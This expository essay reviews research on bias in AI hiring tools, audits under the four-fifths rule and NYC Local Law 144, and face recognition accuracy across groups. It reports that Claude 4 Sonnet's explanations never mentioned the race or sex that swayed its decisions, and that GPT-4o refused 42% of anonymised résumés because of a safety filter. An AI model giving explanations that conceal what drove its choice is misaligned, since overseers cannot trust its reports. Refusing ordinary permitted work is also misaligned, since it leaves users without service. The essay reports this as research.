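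Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave this test to 14 language models. They took 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the US and made four pairs of candidates for each, or 24,024 pairs per model. The model saw one candidate at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to a telephone interview. Pairs that get the same answer cancel out, so the result depends only on the others:

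*gap = (pairs where only the white candidate advances − pairs where only the Black candidate advances) ÷ all pairs*

For GPT-3.5-turbo, the gap is (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of white names. Gao and colleagues compare this with a 1.6-point gap within the same employer in a recent experiment on large US companies.

The table shows six of the models. Positive numbers favour white or male names, and negative numbers favour Black or female names.

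| Model | Release | Race gap (points) | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 | +0.11 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | −1.60 | −0.67 |

None of the 13 models released after GPT-3.5-turbo significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, two of them so slightly that the result could easily be chance given the number of tests, and four showed no clear gap. GPT-5.4-mini had no detectable gap on either race or sex, so a current model need not be biased in either direction. However, the claim that the bias changed direction between generations depends on a single model from 2023.

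Even when the average gap is near zero, a name could still decide the outcome for an individual applicant. GPT-5.4-mini gave the two candidates different answers in 1,775 pairs (7.4%), compared with 5.8% for GPT-3.5-turbo, but its inconsistencies favoured each race about equally often, so they cancelled out in the average.

Gao and colleagues consider a preference in either direction a failure of equal treatment. Some people may regard a small advantage for Black applicants as fair compensation for discrimination by other employers, but the model gives it to anyone with a typically Black name, whether or not other employers have turned them down, and no one chose this policy.

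### Realistic details that defeat anti-bias prompts

An employer worried about such preferences can add an anti-bias prompt (an instruction to disregard race and sex). Earlier studies found that this worked well. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, confirmed the result in simple tests, then made the tests more realistic by adding a company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

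The gaps returned, consistently favouring Black and female candidates, and reached as much as 12 percentage points. Mistral Small, a freely available model, went from a gap of about 2 points to one of 11 points in favour of Black candidates. When the prompt included a description of Meta's culture, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. All of these tests included an anti-bias prompt, and one of the researchers' four prompts explicitly ruled out discrimination in favour of historically disadvantaged groups.

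The gaps remained about as large when Karvonen and Marks deleted phrases in Meta's page about welcoming people from all backgrounds, which might have encouraged the models to favour minorities. The gaps also appeared with descriptions of General Motors and the software company Palantir.

Different acceptance rates may explain part of the gap between the two tests. In the basic test, Mistral Small accepted 87% of candidates, so most were well above its threshold and a slight preference could change few decisions. In the realistic test it accepted only 40%, which probably left more candidates close to the threshold. If so, the added details did not create all of the bias, and some went undetected in the basic test because the model accepted so many candidates. This matters to employers because they rarely interview such a large share of applicants.

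The model's stated reasoning did not reveal the preference. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the candidate's apparent race or sex changed. None of its explanations mentioned race or sex. In one case, the model accepted Tamika Williams because a military career had given her transferable skills. It rejected Todd Baker, who had the same résumé, partly because his experience was mostly in government and the military.

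### Asking a model to ignore what it knows

Anti-bias prompts can also change decisions in ways that have little to do with the gap between groups. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* measured this in January 2026 with 65 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan or award a scholarship. The researchers wrote eight versions of each decision, one for each combination of two sexes and four races, and a blind version that mentioned neither sex nor race. The table shows how far, on average, the models' answers to the eight versions were from their answers to the blind version.

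| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and sex | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you did not know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |

The unit is the change in the log-odds of "yes". A change of 1.34 turns a 50% chance of "yes" into 79% or 21%, and a change of 2.48 turns it into 92% or 8%. Every instruction made the answers less like truly blind ones, and asking the models to imagine not knowing did so the most.

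The same instructions mostly narrowed the gaps between groups, but a gap can close even as the answers move further from those the model gives when it isn't told an applicant's race. Suppose the model has a 50% chance of saying "yes" without that information, and with it, a 60% chance for Black applicants and 50% for white ones. An instruction that raises both figures to 80% removes the gap but leaves both 30 points above the blind figure. Qwen did become more likely to say "yes" when told to ignore race and sex. In other cases the preference reversed. GPT-4.1 favoured men for one scholarship, but favoured women by a larger margin when asked to answer as if it didn't know the applicant's sex.

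Withholding race and sex was more reliable. When the researchers showed each model the answer a separate copy had given without that information, the model usually adopted it, and no significant preference for any group remained. GPT-4.1 chose to consult such a copy in only 24% to 35% of cases when told to ignore race and sex or to answer as if it did not know them.

*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in Japanese. Five models scored 60 Japanese-style résumés under male and female names, and the female versions scored 0.16 points higher on average on a ten-point scale. Telling the models to disregard name and gender made little difference, while deleting the names removed almost the whole gap. However, GPT-4o then refused 42% of the requests because the altered résumés triggered its safety filter.

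Details other than names can also indicate a candidate's race. Karvonen and Marks found that models favoured candidates whose anonymised résumés mentioned a historically Black university over those whose résumés mentioned a mostly white one. Anonymising résumés can also backfire, as it did in the French experiment.

### Editing internal representations

Karvonen and Marks tried to make the model blind from the inside. Like the researchers who removed concepts from language models in the experiments on spillover, they found the direction, *u*, in which the model's internal activity differs between texts about white and Black people. But instead of deleting that direction, they shifted the activity for every new text, *v*, to a neutral point along it:

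*edited v = v − (position of v along u − midpoint between the two groups) × u*

If white candidates average 3 along this direction and Black candidates average 1, the edit moves every candidate to 2 and leaves the rest of the representation unchanged. The researchers did the same for sex, at every layer of the model.

The edit usually cut the gaps to below 1 percentage point, and always to below 2.5. It worked even when the only clue was a university, although the researchers had found the direction using different texts. This result is more encouraging than those from the spillover experiments, perhaps because of the neutral point. Simply deleting the direction left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

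Editing the models also had drawbacks. On a broad test of knowledge, scores fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small and by 3.7 points for the smaller Gemma-3 model. In the realistic tests, the share of candidates that this Gemma model accepted rose from 53.5% to 67.0%. Closing a 12-point gap by raising one group to the other's level would increase the overall share by only about six points if the groups were equally large, so the edit must have changed other decisions as well. Mistral Small's share fell from 39.7% to 32.9%, so it treated the groups equally but offered fewer interviews. An employer would have to check both effects, and could use the method only with a model whose internal workings it can alter, which rules out ordinary customers of GPT or Claude.

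### Audits that find the opposite

Other audits find that language models still favour men. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models to estimate a salary for each of 2,484 candidates. Every candidate appeared in male and female versions with the same work history, education and skills. Each model answered once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert, giving ten sets of results. The male versions got a higher average estimate in all ten, by 1.0% to 2.8%.

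The male and female versions also differed in wording. The male résumés used words such as "decisive" and the female ones words such as "empathetic", because people often describe men and women that way. In a smaller experiment with four of the models, the researchers varied the wording separately from the name, title and pronouns. Masculine wording raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role, while a male name, title and pronouns clearly raised it in only four.

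GPT-4o-mini took part in both this study and the one by Gao and colleagues, so its results show how much depends on the test.

| What the model had to do | What differed between the versions | Result for GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Decide on an interview | Sex, signalled by the name | Women favoured by 1.85 points |
| Estimate a salary | Name, title, pronouns and descriptive words | Men's estimates 1.2% higher |
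| Estimate a salary | Name, title and pronouns only | Men's estimates 0.4% lower, possibly by chance |

The two tasks also differ in kind. Deciding whom to interview is a judgment of merit, and alignment training may well have taught models to be careful with it. Estimating a salary is closer to predicting pay in a labour market where men earn more. A model could therefore favour women in the first task and men in the second without any change in what it has learned about either sex.

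The wording of a job advertisement can also affect how models score candidates. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, asked six small models how well various jobs suited a candidate. Women scored lower when the advertisement used words such as "competitive", and softer wording partly reversed this. Phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" lowered the scores of candidates who were not white. Hoffstedde and colleagues cite earlier work in which minimal changes to a prompt reversed the direction of a bias.

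Averages for race or sex alone can also hide how models treat people of a particular race and sex. Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe a 2025 audit by An and colleagues, with more than 360,000 randomised résumés, in which leading models gave Black men lower scores and Black women higher ones. In a 2024 study by Wilson and Caliskan, software that matches résumés to jobs favoured white names in 85% of comparisons, and Black men did worst. A company that looked only at the average for Black applicants could see a small advantage and wrongly conclude that its model treats Black men well.

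### Is alignment training the cause?

Gao and colleagues suggest that alignment training first pushed models past neutrality and later brought some of them back. Their audit compared finished models, which also differ in size, design and training text, so it did not test this hypothesis. The audits by Karvonen and Marks, Hoffstedde and colleagues, and Keita and colleagues did not test it either.

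Gao and colleagues report that models that favour Black names also tend to favour women, which is indirect evidence that a single kind of training caused both preferences. But this pattern depends on GPT-3.5-turbo, which favoured white and male names. Among the 12 later models with results for both race and gender, the two gaps are almost unrelated.

*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) uses a better test, comparing the same model before and after alignment. It had ten such pairs choose between candidates for 177 occupations, using résumés that explicitly stated each candidate's sex, race and disability status. Alignment made the advantages of female and Black candidates about five times as large, and the disadvantage of disabled candidates about two and a half times as large.

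These figures are less dramatic than they sound, because the models barely responded to qualifications before alignment, and a model that chooses almost at random can't discriminate much. Alignment multiplied the influence of every qualification by between 3.4 and 4.5. Relative to qualifications, being female or Black therefore became only about 10% to 50% more important, and disability became less important. Alignment also covers much more than bias, including teaching a model to follow instructions. The experiment shows that alignment as a whole enlarged these preferences, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the anti-bias part.

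There is weak evidence that the anti-bias part of alignment plays a role. Wang and colleagues searched the safety portion of the published alignment data for a model called Olmo. Examples that argue for equal treatment were 34% rarer for disability than for gender, and 40% rarer than for race. Disability was also the only one of the three that counted more heavily against candidates after alignment. With only three groups to compare, this pattern could be a coincidence.

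Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, made a similar comparison with ten other pairs of models and got a different result. They signalled race and sex only through names. Training after the first stage raised the chances of Black and female candidates by 1.1 to 1.5 points, and a few unusual models accounted for most of this. Two of them, Gemma 3 and Granite 4, had favoured white candidates by about 7 points before the later training and were close to neutral afterwards, so it removed a bias without overcorrecting.

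The size of the effect may therefore depend on whether a résumé states a person's race and sex or only implies them, though the two studies also used different models. Neither study supports the idea that alignment always overcorrects.

Wang and colleagues also compared aligned models with human employers, using the combined results of past résumé experiments.

| Candidates | Human employers | Aligned language models |
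|---|---|---|
| Black, compared with white | 32% fewer positive responses | 9% more |
| Female, compared with male | 4% more | 13% more |
| Disabled, compared with non-disabled | 41% fewer | 6% fewer |

The models treated candidates more equally than employers did on race and disability, but less equally on sex. The comparison is rough, because the employers decided whether to respond to fictitious applications they believed were real, while the models had to choose one of two candidates. But it suggests that a company that replaced an overcorrected model with human recruiters could discriminate more.

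The most consistent change Bone and colleagues found concerned age, which audits of hiring models examine less than race and sex. After the later training, eight of the ten models became less likely to choose candidates over 45 instead of candidates under 35. The models also agreed with one another more, mainly because they had become better at judging qualifications. The share of candidates whom at least nine of the ten models usually passed over rose from 5.6% to 17.3% (20.1% for the older group and 14.5% for the younger). If many employers rely on such models, an older applicant rejected by one employer is likely to be rejected by the next.

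## Bias audits that pass discriminatory systems

Employers that buy hiring software can rarely inspect how it works, so they rely on bias audits, in which an auditor compares how often the software selects people from different groups. An audit that misses discrimination can itself do harm, because a pass gives employers and the authorities a reason to stop looking for it.

The usual yardstick in the US is the four-fifths rule. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, explain that it has two parts in practice. A group suffers adverse impact if its impact ratio is below 0.8 and the difference is too large to put down to chance:

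*z = difference in selection rates ÷ √(p(1 − p)(1/m + 1/n))*

Here *p* is the combined selection rate of the two groups, and *m* and *n* are the numbers of applicants in each. A *z* of 1.96 or more counts as significant.

### How two failures add up to a pass

Suppose a company uses the same software to fill finance jobs and warehouse jobs, and each job attracts 100 applicants from group X and 100 from group Y.

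| | Group X advances | Group Y advances | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 30 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Warehouse | 72 of 100 | 42 of 100 | 0.58 |
| Both jobs pooled | 102 of 200 | 102 of 200 | 1.00 |

The software fails the rule for both jobs, with a *z* of about 4.3 in each. But an auditor who pools the two jobs finds that 51% of each group advances. The software's preference for group X in the warehouse doesn't help someone from group X who wants to work in finance.

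Pooling can also hide a disparity when no job favors the disadvantaged group. If the company has the same finance job and four other jobs of equal size in which both groups advance at 60%, the pooled rates are 54% and 60%. The pooled ratio is 0.90, although the ratio for the finance job alone is 0.50.

Auditors have a reason to pool data, since tests on small samples can miss large disparities. If only ten people from each group apply for the finance job, and three advance from one group and six from the other, the ratio is still 0.50, but *z* falls to 1.35 and the difference is not statistically significant.

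### A vendor that tried to debias every model

Bommasani and colleagues obtained records from pymetrics, a company that screened applicants for 156 large employers, covering 4,197,168 applications for 1,746 positions between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed, trust and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees from that of random people in pymetrics' database. The model then recommended or did not recommend each applicant. Positions drew 2,404 applications on average, so employers probably never read applications the model did not recommend.

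Pymetrics aimed to remove bias from every model. In an earlier study that the company paid for, outside researchers inspected seven models and confirmed that the training constrained them to avoid adverse impact. Pymetrics researchers had also published pooled results, which showed no difference large enough to prompt scrutiny.

Bommasani and colleagues got the same result when they pooled the data. The software recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. They then tested each position separately, following US guidelines.

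| Group | Positions with adverse impact on the group | Share of the group's applications sent to those positions |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 10.62% | 25.87% |
| Asian | 5.32% | 14.74% |
| Hispanic | 0.80% | 1.56% |
| White | 0.46% | 0.82% |

If Black and Asian applicants to those positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most selected group, about 11,500 more applications from Black people and 29,300 more from Asian people would have advanced. Black women fared worst. Their average impact ratio across positions was 0.803, which just passes, but 44% of their applications went to positions with adverse impact on them.

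Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the same researchers, illustrates the problem with an imaginary tool that favours Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rejects them for finance jobs. The real data are more like the second example above, with one unfair job among several fair ones. Few positions had adverse impact on white applicants, so little offset the positions that disadvantaged Black applicants.

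The summary also says that the tools increase racial bias, but the study can't show this because it has no results from the same employers without the software. It also has no results from the same models without debiasing, so it can't show that debiasing caused the disparity. It is evidence that debiasing fell short and that a pooled check did not detect the disparity. Debiasing may have fallen short because the people whose data pymetrics used to build a model differed from later applicants, but the study did not test this.

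The study also does not establish that the software was worse than human recruiters. Bommasani and colleagues cite an experiment with fictitious applications that found discrimination against distinctively Black names in 7% of positions. That figure is not directly comparable to the 10.62%, because the experiment used equally qualified candidates and the 10.62% does not account for qualifications.

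Adverse impact can justify an investigation, but it isn't automatically illegal. An employer may have a sound business reason for its test and lack a less discriminatory way to meet the same need. Bommasani and colleagues could not tell whether such an alternative existed, or how well the games predicted job performance.

Missing data make the size of the problem uncertain. Only about 40% of applicants gave their race, and only 772 of the 1,746 positions had enough data to test for adverse impact on Black applicants. Of those 772, 136 failed the ordinary test, and 82 (10.62%) still failed after a correction for the false alarms that come from testing many positions at once.

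### Rejection by every employer

If two employers use the same vendor, an applicant whom one turns down may not get a fresh assessment from the other. Applicants could play the pymetrics games only once every 330 days, and the company reused the results for any further applications. In 42 cases, different employers shared a model, so an applicant to both would get the same score.

Bommasani and colleagues use the term "systemic rejection" for cases where the software recommends an applicant for none of the positions they applied to. This happened to 10% of people who applied to four positions and 4% of those who applied to ten. On average, the software rejected 41.8% of applications. If every position had that rejection rate and decided independently, about 3% of people who applied to four positions and 0.02% of those who applied to ten would be rejected by all of them. Systemic rejection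 was also significantly more common than predicted by a more careful baseline that used each position's actual rejection rate.

They contrast this with the experiment that sent fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, the share of applicants whom every company ignored was about what independent decisions would produce. But the experimenters made the fictitious applicants equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in ability, and several employers may reject the same person for the same good reason. Their study has no independent measure of ability, so it can't show how much of the excess comes from shared software.

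The group with the most applications was also small. Only 522 people applied to ten positions, and 4% of them is about 20. To test the effect of applying more widely, the researchers had pymetrics score 939 applicants with 495 models. Every applicant had recommendations from at least 52 models. But when the simulated applicants tried a plausible range of jobs, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of systemic rejection below 0.1%, compared with ten if decisions had been independent.

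A four-fifths test can't detect systemic rejection, because the test compares groups and such rejection could affect every group equally. An audit of a single employer can't detect systemic rejection either.

### Equal hiring, unequal shortlists in Barcelona

Pooling jobs at different salaries can hide a disparity even within one organisation. Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency, uses a commercial search platform, TalentClue, to find candidates for employers. An agency analyst turns each vacancy into keywords and filters, reviews the profiles the platform returns, and draws up a shortlist.

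Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, examined about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairings from 2017 to 2022. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. Shortlisting rates for different kinds of vacancy were less even.

| Vacancies | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
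| Salary under €15,000 | 9.5% | 9.4% | 1.01 |
| €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.4% | 9.5% | 0.79 |
| Over €24,000 | 6.7% | 8.1% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.1% | 11.7% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.0% | 11.9% | 0.76 |

The gap appeared in the better jobs. Women were also matched to lower-paid vacancies than men in 15 of 20 sectors. People aged 55 and over, who make up 15.6% of the city's labour force, were missing from the data. The agency may have failed to reach them or filtered them out, or someone may have removed their records when preparing the data. TalentClue lets analysts filter by age and sex, but nobody recorded whether they did.

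The audit doesn't establish whether the platform, the analysts or the mix of candidates produced these gaps. It had no data on qualifications or experience, which could explain part of them. Galdón-Clavell documents no deliberate intervention, so Barcelona is not a case of a bias correction gone wrong. The case does show that a reassuring total can hide gaps in human decisions as well as in a model's.

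The result also depended on the year. The gap in shortlisting between men and women shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, while the share of candidates shortlisted fell by half. Galdón-Clavell, whose firm Eticas sells audits, argues for continuous monitoring for this reason. The firm has a financial interest in that conclusion, but a single year's figure would have misrepresented the period.

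### New York's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in 2023, bars employers from using an automated tool to select candidates unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. Fines start at $500, according to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026).

Few employers published audits. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of 19 audits in the first six months. Galdón-Clavell cites a 2024 study of 391 employers by Wright and colleagues, in which about 20 employers (5%) had posted an audit. Of those audits, 96% reported impact ratios above 0.8.

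That pass rate is weak evidence about the software in use. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, so one that has published no audit may be breaking the law or may have decided that it is exempt. An employer that expects a bad result has a motive to decide that it is exempt. The published audits may therefore come mostly from employers with good results.

New York City did little to check whether employers complied with Local Law 144, its AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that New York State's Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025. The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations where the city had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The Comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent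 Bronx (2025), explains that the city had trouble recognising violations when employers did not disclose that they used AI. Enforcement may improve, because WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes an agency with more money, more staff and a more aggressive commissioner, though it is describing the agency's work in general rather than its enforcement of this law.

Even full compliance would leave some discrimination undetected. The audits cover race, ethnicity and sex, so they would not reveal when a tool disadvantages older applicants, as some language models do. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the city's worked example also appears to merge data from several employers before calculating the ratios. An auditor who applied that method to the pymetrics data would have passed the software.

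When a tool scores candidates instead of giving a yes or no, Local Law 144 compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue that this comparison can't reliably detect bias because it ignores differences elsewhere in the range. Suppose 50 of 100 applicants in each group score above the median, so the ratio between the groups' rates is 1. If an employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 18 of them are from group Y and two from group X, the ratio of interview rates is 0.11.

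The rules leave much else to the auditor, including what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes. Some auditors think the required calculation is not enough by itself. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), by a team that has published audits under the law, says a purely mathematical view of bias is not enough to prevent discriminatory outcomes. The team holds that a rigorous calculation first requires a review of the company's governance and risk assessment.

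### Tuning a system to the test

A weak test can overlook existing discrimination, and it can also create new discrimination if a vendor adjusts its software to pass. Suppose the warehouse job in the first example had originally been fair, with 60 of 100 applicants advancing from each group, while the finance job was as unfair as before. The pooled rates would be 45% for group X and 60% for group Y, a ratio of 0.75, which fails the test.

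The vendor could repair the finance model, or it could leave that model alone and change the warehouse model so that 72 people from group X and 42 from group Y advance. The second option raises the pooled ratio to 1, but no finance applicant is better off and 18 warehouse applicants from group Y lose their chance to advance. This harm comes from the correction, unlike the disparity in the pymetrics data. None of the studies here found a vendor doing this, but an automatic procedure that targets a pooled ratio could produce the same result without anyone intending it.

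A report can also make a system look fairer than it is even when every number in it is correct. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) describes several cases in which the published rate supported one conclusion and another figure that the audit had already calculated supported the opposite. Regulators and buyers usually see only the report, not the code behind it, so they can't find the second figure themselves. The paper proposes nine items that every report should contain. Publishing them would take little extra work because the auditor already has most of the material, but someone still has to require it.

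### Does a certificate legitimise a system that nobody should use?

Balayn and Gürses, in *Beyond Debiasing*, a report for the campaign group European Digital Rights, question the assumption behind all these criticisms that a better test would solve the problem. They argue that lawmakers should decide what counts as discrimination, when it occurs and how much correction is enough, but that regulators who rely on debiasing leave those decisions to technology companies. The focus on debiasing also draws attention away from whether the system's task is scientifically sound or desirable.

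Hiring software that rejected applicants at random would treat every group equally, so it would pass a bias audit despite being useless. A more sinister system, such as one meant to infer criminal tendencies from faces, could also be adjusted to flag an equal share of each race, but its judgments would be no better founded.

Sarah Chander, a policy adviser at European Digital Rights, goes further in the foreword, writing that the focus on debiasing may promote the uptake of systems that "fundamentally discriminate". This is plausible, because a buyer worried about discrimination may treat a certificate as permission. But testing the claim requires evidence of what buyers would have done without the certificate, which neither the pymetrics study nor the record of Local Law 144 provides. Amsterdam is a counterexample, since the city abandoned its welfare model when it could not rule out discrimination.

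Balayn and Gürses would keep debiasing for the narrow uses that suit it, but they want policymakers to shift attention towards independent audits that also examine a system's purpose. They also want the people affected to be able to trigger an audit and challenge a system's use. On this view, an auditor of the pymetrics games would first check whether they measure anything an employer needs to know, and only then whether they select groups equally.

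Asking that question first seems right for a system with no legitimate purpose. The question is less decisive for hiring, where employers have to choose among applicants somehow. Banning a screening tool would return the decision to recruiters, and the résumé experiments show that they discriminate too.

### Finer audits and better access

Auditing itself exposed these failures, which is the strongest reply to sceptics. Bommasani and colleagues used the same four-fifths rule as the vendor but applied it to each position. Galdón-Clavell used the same ratio but split the vacancies by salary and hours. The Comptroller's staff found 16 more possible violations than the city did by examining the same companies more closely. These results are a stronger reason to improve audits than to abandon them.

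All three depended on access that outsiders seldom get. The agreement with pymetrics let the company review a paper for 30 days before publication and remove confidential information, but not veto the findings. Few vendors would volunteer such access, and Bommasani and colleagues worry that their results will discourage other vendors from doing so. They suggest that legislators consider requiring vendors to open their data to researchers, as the European Union already requires of very large online platforms.

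Dividing applicants by position, race and sex makes an audit more detailed, but it soon leaves groups too small to test, and testing hundreds of groups produces false alarms. An auditor can correct for the false alarms, as Bommasani and colleagues did, but the correction also makes the audit miss some real disparities. For a small employer, pooling several years of applications for the same job may be better than pooling different jobs.

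On 8 December 2026, the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission voted 2–1 to rescind its 1978 selection standards, including the four-fifths rule, as TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* (2026) reports. Employers can still be liable for disparate impact under the Civil Rights Act, and New York's law still requires impact ratios under the city's own rules.

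The commission also voted to stop collecting yearly figures on the race and sex of large companies' workers, which it had gathered since 1966, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). Those figures helped the commission decide where to look for discrimination, though they could not have revealed the pattern at pymetrics because they covered employees, not applicants. Without such records, an auditor has to ask people for their race and sex or guess, and about 60% of pymetrics applicants had not given their race.

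## Collecting data on minorities to correct bias

Auditors need to know people's race or sex to compare groups. Many corrections, including reweighting and separate thresholds, need the same information, and a model that lacks it can misjudge a whole group. But collecting it can do harm, because companies can misuse or lose records of people's race, health or sexuality, and they usually want the most new data from the groups their systems serve worst.

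Developers trying to correct bias seek out data on small groups because error rates are hard to measure in a small sample. Suppose face recognition software wrongly matches 4% of people in some group. A tester with photographs of 50 of them has a 13% chance of seeing no errors. With photographs of 500, the tester would expect about 20.

NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, which summarises the US agency's tests, explains that false matches can also arise when a group is under-represented in an algorithm's training images. The obvious remedy is to photograph more of the group's members, but that won't fix every gap. Missed matches depend heavily on picture quality, which suffers, for example, when a camera underexposes dark skin or points at the wrong angle for very tall or short people. An airport can fix those problems with better lighting and cameras.

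### Face scans for gift cards

Two studies made differences in face software's accuracy between groups widely known. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. In 2019 NIST reported accuracy gaps between groups in most of the nearly 200 face recognition algorithms it had tested on more than 18 million images, according to *NIST Releases First of-its-Kind Report Detailing Demographic Differences in Face Recognition Algorithms*.

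In October 2019 the New York Daily News reported that a Google contractor had sent workers to scan the faces of people with darker skin in return for $5 gift cards. Google said it wanted face unlocking on its Pixel 4 phone to work for all skin tones. Former workers said that managers had told them to target homeless Black people in Atlanta, and that some people didn't know their faces were being recorded. Google suspended the project.

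In January 2019, IBM released Diversity in Faces, a set of about a million photographs from Flickr, to help researchers make face recognition fairer. NBC News reported that people in the pictures had not agreed to this use. The photographers had chosen licences that let others copy their pictures, but such a licence doesn't show that the people photographed consented.

In both cases, the harm came from how the companies got the data, and it would remain even if the software improved. Developers can get informed consent instead. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), a test of UK police software, got it from 401 actors, extras and police cadets. But the test also used about 180,000 custody photographs, which police can take without consent.

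### How large the gaps are now

Leading algorithms now nearly always find a person who is in the database if the photograph is good and not too old, but false match rates still vary by group. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a presentation of NIST's results, gives one algorithm's rates for men aged 20 to 35 at a single threshold. The algorithm wrongly matched about 1 in 24,000 pairs of different men born in Poland, 1 in 1,600 pairs born in Vietnam and 1 in 1,550 pairs born in Ghana.

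These rates are tiny for a phone that compares two faces. They matter much more when police compare one face with many:

*chance of at least one false match = 1 − (1 − false match rate)^N*

Here *N* is the number of people in the database. If it holds 1,000 men born in the same country as the man in the photograph, the chance is 4% for Poland and 48% for Ghana. These figures only illustrate the effect, because police can use a stricter threshold for searches and some search software doesn't work by comparing pairs. They do weaken a defence made by the Security Industry Association, a trade body. Its *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* points out that in one of NIST's examples, the rate for Black women was ten times that for white men but still only 0.1%.

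The National Physical Laboratory measured searches directly, with the software that UK police use to search custody photographs. The middle column of the table shows how often a search returned a match for someone who was not in the database.

| Person searched for | False match at threshold 0.8 | Correct match at threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 91% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 98% |
| Black | 5.5% | 87% |

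Among Black people, the false match rate was 9.9% for women and 0.4% for men. The person at risk is usually a lookalike in the database, whom police may then investigate, rather than the person in the photograph.

At the stricter threshold of 0.9, the software produced no false matches in 3,914 searches. It still found the right person in 91.9% of searches, down from 99.9% with no threshold. Police could therefore remove most of this bias by raising the threshold, without photographing anyone new, but they would have to accept missing more suspects, and many did not. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces successfully lobbied to use a system known to be biased after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects.

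A stricter threshold may also work less well in practice than in the test. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports that the real database holds about 19 million images, roughly 100 times as many as the laboratory used. Each search therefore has more chances to find a lookalike.

Police were also using version 5.5 of the software when the current one was 5.9, and the manufacturer says later versions have much less bias, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The Home Office has since chosen another company's algorithm, which the laboratory found can run accurately at settings with no significant differences between groups.

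### Does better recognition mean more surveillance?

Some opponents of face recognition think that making it more accurate for Black people does not help them. They argue that if police already watch a group more closely than others, software that recognises its members more reliably will lead to more stops and arrests. On this view, a company that photographs Black people to correct bias is asking them to help build a tool that others will use against them.

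Essex Police's live face recognition may be an example of overcorrection. *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, by Wilding and Booth, reports that the force paused its use after a University of Cambridge study. The researchers had 188 actors walk past the cameras. The system recognised about half of those on a watchlist, and it recognised Black participants significantly more often than others. A Black offender was therefore more likely to be caught than a white one. The developers may have trained the algorithm too heavily on Black faces, but nobody has established that.

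Black people also made up four of the six people the system misidentified, though they were only a quarter of the participants. That would happen by chance only about 4% of the time. Both results would follow if the algorithm generally gave Black faces higher similarity scores, since a single threshold would then let through more correct and more false matches for them. In that case, changing the settings could help with both. Essex Police has revised its procedures and says it is ready to use the cameras again.

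Other tests of live systems are more reassuring. The National Physical Laboratory found that the technology used in Essex matched Black men most often and white men least often, but the difference could have been due to chance. The Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition* reports no significant differences between groups at two of the three thresholds the laboratory focused on.

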